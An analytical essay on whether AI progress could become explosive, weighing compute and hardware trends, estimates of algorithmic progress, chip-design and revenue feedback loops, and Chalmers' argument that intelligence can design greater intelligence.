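Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a hundredfold increase about every three years. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. This growth is faster than Kurzweil's curve, but most of it has a different cause.

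Epoch AI separately estimates that AI chip performance per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year. If total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much, spending on chips must be growing about 2.5-fold. If chips stopped getting cheaper but spending kept growing at that rate, capacity would still double about every nine months.

The same pattern is clearer at individual companies. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. Annualized, that is a ninetyfold rise in about three years. If the computation each dollar buys grew 30 per cent a year, it would have slightly more than doubled over the same period. Some of this money pays for serving customers, so the total overstates the growth in training spending, but the gap between ninetyfold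 and twofold is too wide for that to matter much. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is now growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

The modern hardware argument differs greatly from the original one. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated how much computing power $1,000 would buy, and that trend now accounts for only about a fifth of the doublings in AI computing capacity. The rest depends on how long investors will keep paying.

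### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Models have also improved because developers learned to train them better. Researchers compare the two causes using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory uses 4.5 times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need a third as much compute as last year's for the same result, its effective compute has increased 13.5-fold.

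Nobody observes the efficiency gain directly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two ways to infer it. One is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and see how quickly the compute they needed fell over time. The other is to fit a statistical model in which capability depends on compute and date. Both treat whatever compute can't explain as software progress, much as economists credit technology with the growth that labour and capital can't explain.

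The estimates differ widely. Using the statistical method in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their data ended in 2023, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) estimated about 3.5-fold for the whole training process, according to Cunningham and colleagues, while Epoch AI lists the same work at threefold. Ho's best guess for the whole process in 2026 is tenfold, and he gives an 80 per cent probability that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

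The table below shows how much of the growth in effective compute comes from training compute under each estimate of algorithmic progress, assuming that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Each share is a fraction of the total doublings per year. For example, 4.5-fold growth in compute is about 2.2 doublings and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency is about 1.6, so compute supplies 58 per cent of the total.

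| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 9× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues (pretraining only) | 3× | 13.5× | 58% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 15.8× | 55% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 45× | 40% |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 225× | 28% |

Compute therefore accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of the growth, if the method works at all, which is doubtful for several reasons. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 240 million-fold (5^12) a year. Nobody believes this figure, but other estimates rest on only a handful of such pairs. Whitfill has also objected that the 2024 model assumes every laboratory has equally good software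 at any given date, and Epoch AI accepts that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

Software progress can also be measured either at the frontier or among the models catching up to it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability falls about sixtyfold a year. Many of the models that set these records are smaller ones that arrive after leading models have already reached that capability. The rate of catch-up matters a great deal for the spread of AI, but it is a poor guide to how fast software advances the frontier.

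Other estimates are surprisingly close to one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that imply the required compute halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is less reassuring because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and none separates the effect of new ideas from the effects of scale and data.

Data may be the larger omission. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that changes in architecture could explain so large a gain, since the two designs are fairly similar. Developers now filter their training text heavily, pay for expert-written examples, and generate synthetic data with other models. In an early case of this last approach, called distillation, researchers trained DistilBERT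 to imitate a larger model, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency is misleading because the 3 per cent figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which the smaller model learned to imitate. When researchers count only the smaller model's compute, they attribute to software some progress that came from hardware. It is uncertain how often this happens with leading models, because companies rarely disclose which models they distilled from others.

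### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out by experiment which inventions were responsible. If the gain came from a long series of inventions, researchers should be able to remove them from a modern model one at a time and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss.

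They did this with small models, and most of the changes they tested made only a slight difference. None gave as much as a fourfold gain. The gains also overlapped. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that one group of later refinements to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, should have given a 3.5-fold gain if their separate gains multiplied, but together they gave only 1.3-fold. Even the switch from an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, to a modern transformer gave only about a sixfold gain, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated sixtyfold.

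The team then repeated the comparison at different sizes, training transformers and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on web text. The smallest models gave the sixfold gap. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, the transformer's advantage had grown to 26-fold.

The scaling laws fitted in a later revision of the paper show why. The avoidable loss falls with the 0.093rd power of compute for the transformer and with the 0.067th power for the LSTM. This small difference compounds. Each time a developer uses ten times as much compute on a transformer, the compute an LSTM would need to match it rises about 24-fold, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. An invention of this kind is therefore worth thousands of times more on a very large computer than on a small one, where it is worth little.

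The second big gain came from the Chinchilla paper, in which Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of data should grow together. Developers had been following Kaplan's scaling law, which led them to put most of their extra compute into larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction makes little difference at moderate scale but yields about a tenfold gain at the frontier.

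The original version of the paper combined these results and extrapolated them to the largest training runs of 2025. It put the total gain over the LSTM at 21,400-fold, with the transformer contributing 846-fold and the Chinchilla correction nearly tenfold. Counted in doublings, these two changes supplied 91 per cent of the progress the team measured. For 2012 to 2023, the span that Ho and colleagues studied, the original version gave a gain of 6,930-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. The revision lowered this to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

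Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as algorithmic progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The same inventions in the same years give both rates, so algorithmic progress has no single speed. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical modern transformer that developers train with more compute each year but don't otherwise change. Even with no new inventions, its efficiency appears to grow by more than 60 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

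### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were tiny by industry standards, with final runs of three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 model. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, and calls the extrapolation heroic. Small errors in the exponents matter when extrapolating that far. In the revised version, changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter either way, while holding the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, changes the total gain from 3,360-fold to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain across that range.

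The paper may understate how much progress depends on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold improvement. Forethought cites two later studies in which the benefit grows with compute. It reaches sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

The larger gap in the evidence is that the experiments measured only pretraining loss. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has probably improved AI more in recent years than any change in architecture. Forethought suspects that this kind of reinforcement learning also depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before developers can reward it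 for doing so, but says there is no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI observes that capabilities rose during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which improvements in data explain better than scale does.

### What software could do on fixed hardware

If these results are even roughly right, they support the hardware view, because part of the progress that researchers had credited to algorithms appeared only as compute grew. Compute trends are therefore better evidence about capability than a simple division of progress between compute and algorithms suggests. The historical rate of software progress also overstates what software alone would have achieved on a fixed stock of machines, which complicates the case for a software-driven explosion.

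Forethought estimated the size of the overstatement using the original version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every seven months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP throughout, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, which can happen only once. Estimates of the returns to research are based on these growth rates, so the error carries over to them.

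Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme illustration in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the algorithms' quality, A. Suppose that T and A are both 10, so capability is 100. Many AI researchers then raise A to 1,000. Capability stays at 100 because the better algorithms help only with larger training runs. This obstacle would remain even if the researchers' experiments required no compute.

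They also give a good reason not to treat the illustration as a forecast. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A laboratory that knew its compute would never grow would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do. AI researchers with a fixed stock of hardware would have the same incentive. Past data can't show how much they would find, because no leading company has had to work under that constraint.

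Forethought adds that scale dependence makes the past a worse guide, so estimates based on it could be too high or too low. If each new level of compute makes a different set of algorithms worth using, the set available at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP could be much richer or much poorer than anything researchers have seen. I. J. Good's argument would then work better in a world that already had enormous computers. Overall, the evidence favours a lower estimate of what software can do on today's machines but doesn't rule out a high one.

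### The limits of power and capital

Whether compute can keep growing at its recent pace depends mainly on money. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are already investing a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. If that spending quadrupled every year for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion, roughly a third of current US GDP. One company can't spend that much unless AI has first made the economy far larger, so the trend must either slow within a few years or depend on the same acceleration it is supposed to help predict.

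Cunningham and colleagues report that the revenue of AI companies has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic growing faster, but that outside investors still finance much of the spending. If those investors lost confidence, the growth of compute could slow well before the size of the economy limited it.

Electricity is a nearer constraint. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40 per cent more computation per unit of energy each year. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, its demand for power still more than doubles, and power stations and grid connections take years to build. Local opposition adds to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* of at least twenty American data centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

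AI progress would slow severely even if spending only levelled off. If budgets stayed flat and chips improved by 30 per cent a year, a hundredfold increase in training compute would take more than seventeen years instead of three, and the efficiency gains that depend on scale would also arrive more slowly.

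## Computers that speed up the design of computers

Chip performance per dollar now improves by only about 30 per cent a year, but AI might raise that rate. If AI systems took over chip design, better chips would let more of them run, or let them run faster, so they would design the next chips sooner. Forecasts based on past prices would then be too low, because those prices come from a period when people designed the chips.

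### The speed explosion

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the simplest form of this feedback a speed explosion. Suppose human-level AI systems need two years of work for each doubling of processor speed, and that they run on the processors they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year. The third doubling takes six months, the fourth takes three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

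Chalmers credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff. But *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) models growth in the number of researchers and holds their speed constant. Its first equation is dc/dt = R × x, where c is the size of the computer science community, including AI systems, and starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI computers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The second equation, d(ln x)/dt = A × c, makes the percentage growth of x proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A so that human computer scientists alone would double x every four years. When AI systems have doubled the size of the community, x doubles every two years.

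In this model c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive level of spending. It does so in less than five years if a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth more than twenty-one. Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and, at the going rate of improvement, $100 million forty years later. If someone then spent $10 million a year, c would become infinite eleven years after that. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He singled out as critical the assumption that computation would keep getting exponentially cheaper, though for technologies nobody had yet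 discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) examined how fast computing power must grow with knowledge to produce an explosion. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec called this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker ones. If total computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, progress is exponential. If it grows with the square of knowledge, it again becomes infinite at a finite date. Squared growth is somewhat plausible, because the power of each computer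 and the number of computers could both grow in proportion to knowledge.

Four years later, Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that a quantity growing hyperbolically can take a long time to reach infinity if the exponent in its growth equation is barely above 1. With an exponent of 1.01, a quantity that at first doubles every two years takes almost 290 years to become infinite.

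In a 1999 mailing-list discussion of Moravec's work, Hal Finney, who had presented similar equations, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people, but had no data. Solomonoff, also without data, had suggested the opposite in an afterthought to his paper. He reasoned that the parts of one large machine can share all their information, so a machine with the capacity of many scientists should achieve far more than that many scientists working separately.

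Chalmers treats the speed explosion as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion but notes that the two work well together. If every two years of work produced a machine twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and the laws of physics allowed it, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers did not trust hardware trends to predict when AI will arrive, but the speed explosion itself depends on a hardware trend, because two years of work must keep doubling processor speed however many times it has already doubled.

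### A fixed delay in every round

The four-year calculation assumes that every step in making a faster chip speeds up along with the designers. Suppose instead that the first two-year round consists of eighteen months of design and six months of manufacturing, and that only the design speeds up. The second round then takes nine months of design and six of manufacturing, and no round can ever be shorter than six months.

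| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Years taken if everything speeds up | Years taken if manufacturing always needs six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4× | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.50 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 32× | 3.88 | 5.41 |
| 10 | 1,024× | just under 4 | 8.00 |
| 20 | about 1 million× | just under 4 | 13.00 |

After a few rounds, design time hardly matters, and speed doubles about every six months. This is exponential growth at four times the original pace. Even infinitely fast designers could not raise the pace further without a faster way to manufacture chips.

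Ord proves a general version of this result. Growth through a series of rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if the rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up to an infinite amount. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, then a million rounds take about 14 years, but infinitely many take forever. Growth on this schedule can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the finite gain from each round. If the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about a century. Even gains that shrink as 1/n are then enough to reach infinity, because they add up to an infinite amount.

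A curve's steepness is the size of each step up divided by the time the step takes. If that time can't fall below some minimum, larger steps make the curve steeper but never infinitely steep.

If each round of improvement has a minimum length, even very explosive equations do not reach infinity in finite time. Take the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. If improvements take effect continuously, A is infinite after one year. If they take effect only at the end of each year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over 3.2 million after five years. Growth that is much faster than exponential but finite on every date is rare among continuous equations. Ord shows that when rounds take time, it is the normal result of a loop whose gains rise more than in proportion to A.

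Rounds of improvement differ greatly in length. Ord notes that it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips. A better pretraining method takes months, and a better scaffold, the software that lets an AI model use tools and check its work, can take seconds. The shortest loops improve only a small part of an AI system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless other parts improve too. In the scenario he finds most plausible, automation raises the growth rate from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, and growth then stays exponential for a while before levelling off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because a tenfold speed-up alone would bring ten years of progress every year.

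### Was Moore's law ever such a loop?

Engineers have long designed chips on computers, so Moore's law may have been partly a feedback loop. To gauge the strength of this effect, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagined giving Intel's engineers much older or much newer computers, without any of the knowledge that went into the newer ones, and asked how much the pace of progress would change. He guessed that the next doubling might take nineteen months instead of eighteen with ten-year-old machines, and seventeen with machines from ten years in the future. He compared this to a man who buys one bond and spends the interest every year, which raises his income once but doesn't make his wealth compound.

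A commenter replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware, so progress would have slowed severely. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would connect many old computers, and that the extra cost would be a small part of its income. He said that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He also said he was guessing and asked anyone at Intel to correct him.

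The result changes completely if the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they produce. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, Moore's law stays exponential in the engineers' subjective time. If their chips are six doublings ahead, they run 64 times as fast, so progress measured by an outside clock also speeds up 64-fold. Slowdowns would shrink by the same factor, so an obstacle that would take human engineers ten years to get past would take these engineers about two months.

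But the thought experiment assumes that robots and sensors speed up as much as the engineers do. If getting past the obstacle means building a new factory at the usual speed, faster thinking saves little time. Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to show what a strong loop looks like.

### Bostrom's model and the cost of each doubling

Bostrom's model, in which intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months, uses numbers from Moore's law. In Thorstad's account of the model, the speed of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom supposes that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. The same effort would then add one unit when capacity is 1 and a hundred units when capacity is 100, so recalcitrance must fall as capacity rises. Bostrom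 then supposes that the system starts contributing effort in proportion to its own capacity.

Bostrom's figures follow if the system begins by contributing as much effort as everyone else combined. The equation is dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I), where I is intelligence, scaled to start at 1, and k is set so that human effort alone would double I in 18 months. I then becomes infinite in the time human effort alone would take to double it. Moravec's 1999 equation for people and computers adding to knowledge together has the same form.

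Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by putting vastly more labour and capital into research. Thorstad also denies that intelligence has risen in step with the number of transistors. He concludes that improvement has been getting harder and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth under realistic assumptions.

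The eighteen-fold fall weakens the model less than this suggests. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years. The research effort behind them rose eighteen-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of transistor counts. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a similar figure from historical data, about five doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research.

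Both figures describe the same history. Research productivity in Bloom's sense, the percentage growth that a given amount of research produces, fell steeply. But if the researchers were AIs running on chips, and doubling the computation a dollar buys also doubled the research, progress would speed up as long as each doubling of research produced more than one doubling of chip performance. Historically, each doubling of research produced five doublings of chip performance.

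Correcting Bostrom's assumption that past research effort was constant changes his result only slightly. Suppose AI does all the research and capacity at first doubles every two years. With constant past effort, capacity in the model becomes infinite after about 2.9 years. If past effort rose as Bloom and his co-authors found, it takes about 3.6 years. The difference is small because Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit, and the effort needed for each additional transistor fell enormously even though the effort needed for each doubling rose.

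Thorstad's other objection is more serious. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing power, doubling a chip's transistors does not double the intelligence it can support, and Bostrom's equation for intelligence fails. The objection does not rule out a speed explosion, which requires only that better chips run more AI researchers or run them faster.

The historical ratio is imperfect evidence about automated research. It covers all the inputs to research, including laboratories and equipment, whereas AI researchers would mainly add thinking. Davidson and colleagues expect the ratio to be lower for thinking alone, and lower again as chips approach physical limits, but still probably above 1. Research effort also doubled only about once a decade in this period, so the data are of little help in predicting what would happen if it doubled every month while factories kept their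 usual speed.

The same data are evidence that Moore's law was not already a strong loop. Engineers' computers improved enormously between 1971 and 2014, yet each doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Better computers may have slowed this increase, but they were far from offsetting it.

### Automating chip design and chip production

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by the work that AI takes over. In the software loop, AI does the work of researchers at AI companies. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which makes lithography machines). In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials. The table gives their rough estimates for each loop on its own.

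| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories, then many months to print chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10^5 |

The percentages assume that AI has fully automated the work and that people don't slow it through regulation or conflict. The last column is the factor by which each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits. The software figure is the least certain. Part of it comes from comparing the 10^29 FLOP that Davidson and colleagues estimate it would take to train a human-level AI with the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain uses in learning.

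Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies, and because testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. The three loops would therefore probably build on one another. A software explosion would need only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion would add chip research, and a "full-stack" explosion would add production. Davidson and colleagues think that the software and chip technology loops together have about a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and all three together about 90 per cent. If the chances for the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate would be 82.5 per cent. Their lower figure suggests that they expect similar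 obstacles to affect both loops.

AI now helps design chips, but only in narrow ways. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* a learning system that arranges the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, and Google used it on its own AI chips. Other researchers have disputed how much better it is than conventional design software. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google chip. Both systems worked on single steps in a long process, and engineers organised the rest. Yudkowsky's test is the right one here. Unless removing these tools would considerably delay the next generation of chips, the feedback loop through chip design is still weak.

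Parts of the chip technology loop can be fast. Factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist. A new lithography machine takes much longer to have an effect, because its makers must first build it and install it in a factory.

Physical limits would also end the process sooner than the simple models suggest. Davidson and colleagues see room for about a hundredfold improvement in the current kind of chip technology, which is fewer than seven doublings. In the example with six months of manufacturing per round, the designers would use up that room in about six and a half years. They would then need a different kind of chip to improve further. The full factor of a million is based on chips approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit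 of information. That is about twenty doublings, which would take thirteen years in the example. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further improvement.

If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. Scarce materials could slow this growth, though Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. They estimate that chip production could grow by a factor of 10^5 using energy captured on Earth, and by another factor of 10^9 if machines in space captured all of the sun's output. As for speed, a population of fruit flies, each with a brain that acts as a small computer, can double in about a day. A brain that runs only a fly's behaviour is a poor substitute for a general-purpose chip, but Davidson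 and colleagues use the comparison only to argue that doubling times of days are conceivable.

They describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip research are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, and an explosion begins slowly once robots expand production. In the bumpy one, software rapidly improves by a factor of about a thousand, then stalls until better chips and more factories arrive. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking, so progress never visibly pauses. Even in the gradual scenario, effective compute eventually doubles in months or less, because the physical limits are so far away.

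Hardware makes acceleration more likely in these estimates, but also slower to begin. An explosion that depended on better chips would also involve many more people, because it would need the cooperation of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, while a software explosion could take place inside one American company.

### Reinvesting revenue

Hardware can also earn the money to buy more hardware, and this loop requires no AI researchers. An AI company sells access to its models, buys more chips with the revenue and sells more access. It reinvests its earnings, which Yudkowsky's bondholder failed to do. Suppose a dollar's worth of chips earns 50 cents a year after running costs and the company spends all of it on more chips. If nothing else changes, its stock of chips grows by 50 per cent a year. Falling chip prices would raise that rate, but the loop works without them as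 long as the chips earn more than they cost.

Reinvesting revenue at a constant return makes compute grow exponentially at a constant rate. For that rate to rise, each chip would have to earn more as the number of chips rose. More supply normally lowers the price of a service, while more capable AI raises what customers will pay, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The recent growth in compute is poor evidence that AI can finance its own expansion, because outside investors have paid for much of that growth in advance.

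Revenue could nevertheless strengthen another loop. Solomonoff assumed that spending on AI computers stays constant. If spending instead grows in proportion to the research community, as it might if AI researchers earned money for their owners, his equations reach infinity in about seven and a half years rather than eleven. The extra money buys AI researchers sooner, and they make computers cheaper sooner.

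### How weak loops can combine

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate separately may do so together. Ord cites *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson and three co-authors on feedback loops in networks of innovation. In the paper's model, AI can do research as well as people can, and growth is measured in the AI's computational efficiency.

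A simple calculation illustrates how such loops can combine. Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, with a fixed share going to each. Its research speed is chip performance multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose also that each time the total research done doubles, software efficiency rises by only 0.6 of a doubling, or about 52 per cent. If chips don't improve, each doubling of research takes 32 per cent longer than the last, because it requires twice as much work and the AI works only 1.52 times as fast. Progress would slow in the same way if only chips improved, with the same returns.

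If both improve, their gains multiply. Each doubling of past research now makes the workforce about 2.3 times as large, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. In this model, doublings get faster if the returns of the two loops add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.2.

However, hardware gains arrive only after factories have made the new chips and data centres have installed them. Until then, the AI researchers have only better software to work with, and progress slows as it would without the hardware loop. If a physical limit stopped chips from improving, the slowdown would be permanent unless the returns to software research alone were above 1.

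## The argument that intelligence can design greater intelligence

If chips stopped improving, an intelligence explosion would have to come from AI systems that are good at designing AI systems. I. J. Good inferred an explosion from such systems in a single sentence. Chalmers turned that inference into an argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

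He defines three levels of ability. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People will build AI within centuries (the equivalence premise).
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades (the extension premise).
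3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest, that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

None of the premises is about a trend in the price or speed of computers. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. The argument does not depend on this forecast.

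### Human-level AI and extendible methods

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The appeal to evolution is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may evolve on very few planets. Creatures who ask how it arose will always be on one of those planets, however unlikely the event was. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on the original paper, Chalmers accepted that such doubts leave evolution a secondary role, and he relied mainly on brain simulation. Little now depends on this premise, because the critics who matter most for the rest of the argument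 are willing to grant it, as Thorstad does explicitly.

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since making the simulation more exact would not make it more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning is extendible because a developer who has trained one system can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

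Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, which supports the extension premise. But much of the progress in extending them has come from using more compute, and Chalmers first defends the premise by saying that any computing product soon becomes obsolete. That observation comes from decades in which hardware improved very quickly. The premise would probably hold without such improvement, because it fails only if human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, and there is no reason to think evolution stopped just there. It is less certain that greater intelligence would follow "soon after" human-level AI.

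### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers defends the amplification premise by induction. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some factor. Suppose also that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this second assumption the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial one in the argument. If both assumptions hold, the first AI+ can build a successor that exceeds it by the same factor, the successor can do the same, and so on until the machines are superintelligent.

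To see how much depends on this, suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before. The table shows the intelligence of the latest system on a scale where the human designers are 1.

| Generations | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is nine-tenths of the last | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is 1.1 times the last |
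|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.61 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.88 | 2.59 | 4.36 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 2.35 | 6.73 | 134 |
| 50 | 1.21 | 2.64 | 117 | about 10^20 |

If the gains halve with each generation, progress stalls almost immediately. If they shrink by a tenth each time, progress lasts longer, but intelligence never exceeds 2.65 times its starting level. Under the proportionality thesis, the gains stay constant, and intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains grow, it passes that level after 20 generations and then explodes.

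The argument does not need the thesis to hold exactly. If the gains shrink by 1 per cent each time (10 per cent, then 9.9, then 9.8), intelligence passes 100 times the human level after 65 generations and levels off at about 17,000 times. If they shrink by 2 per cent, the limit is still about 130 times the human level. Chalmers makes the same allowance, since he needs the thesis to hold only among systems of one suitable type, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. So a critic must show that returns fade quickly, not just that they fade eventually, which almost everyone accepts.

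The table shows the number of generations but not how long they take. At one generation a year, a hundredfold gain would take half a century. To get from "eventually" to "soon after", Chalmers adds an ancillary premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain and so complete each step faster than people did. This premise makes the argument depend on hardware, but it only requires machines that are already fast, not machines that keep getting faster. Ever shorter generations are necessary only for Ord's extreme case, in which growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

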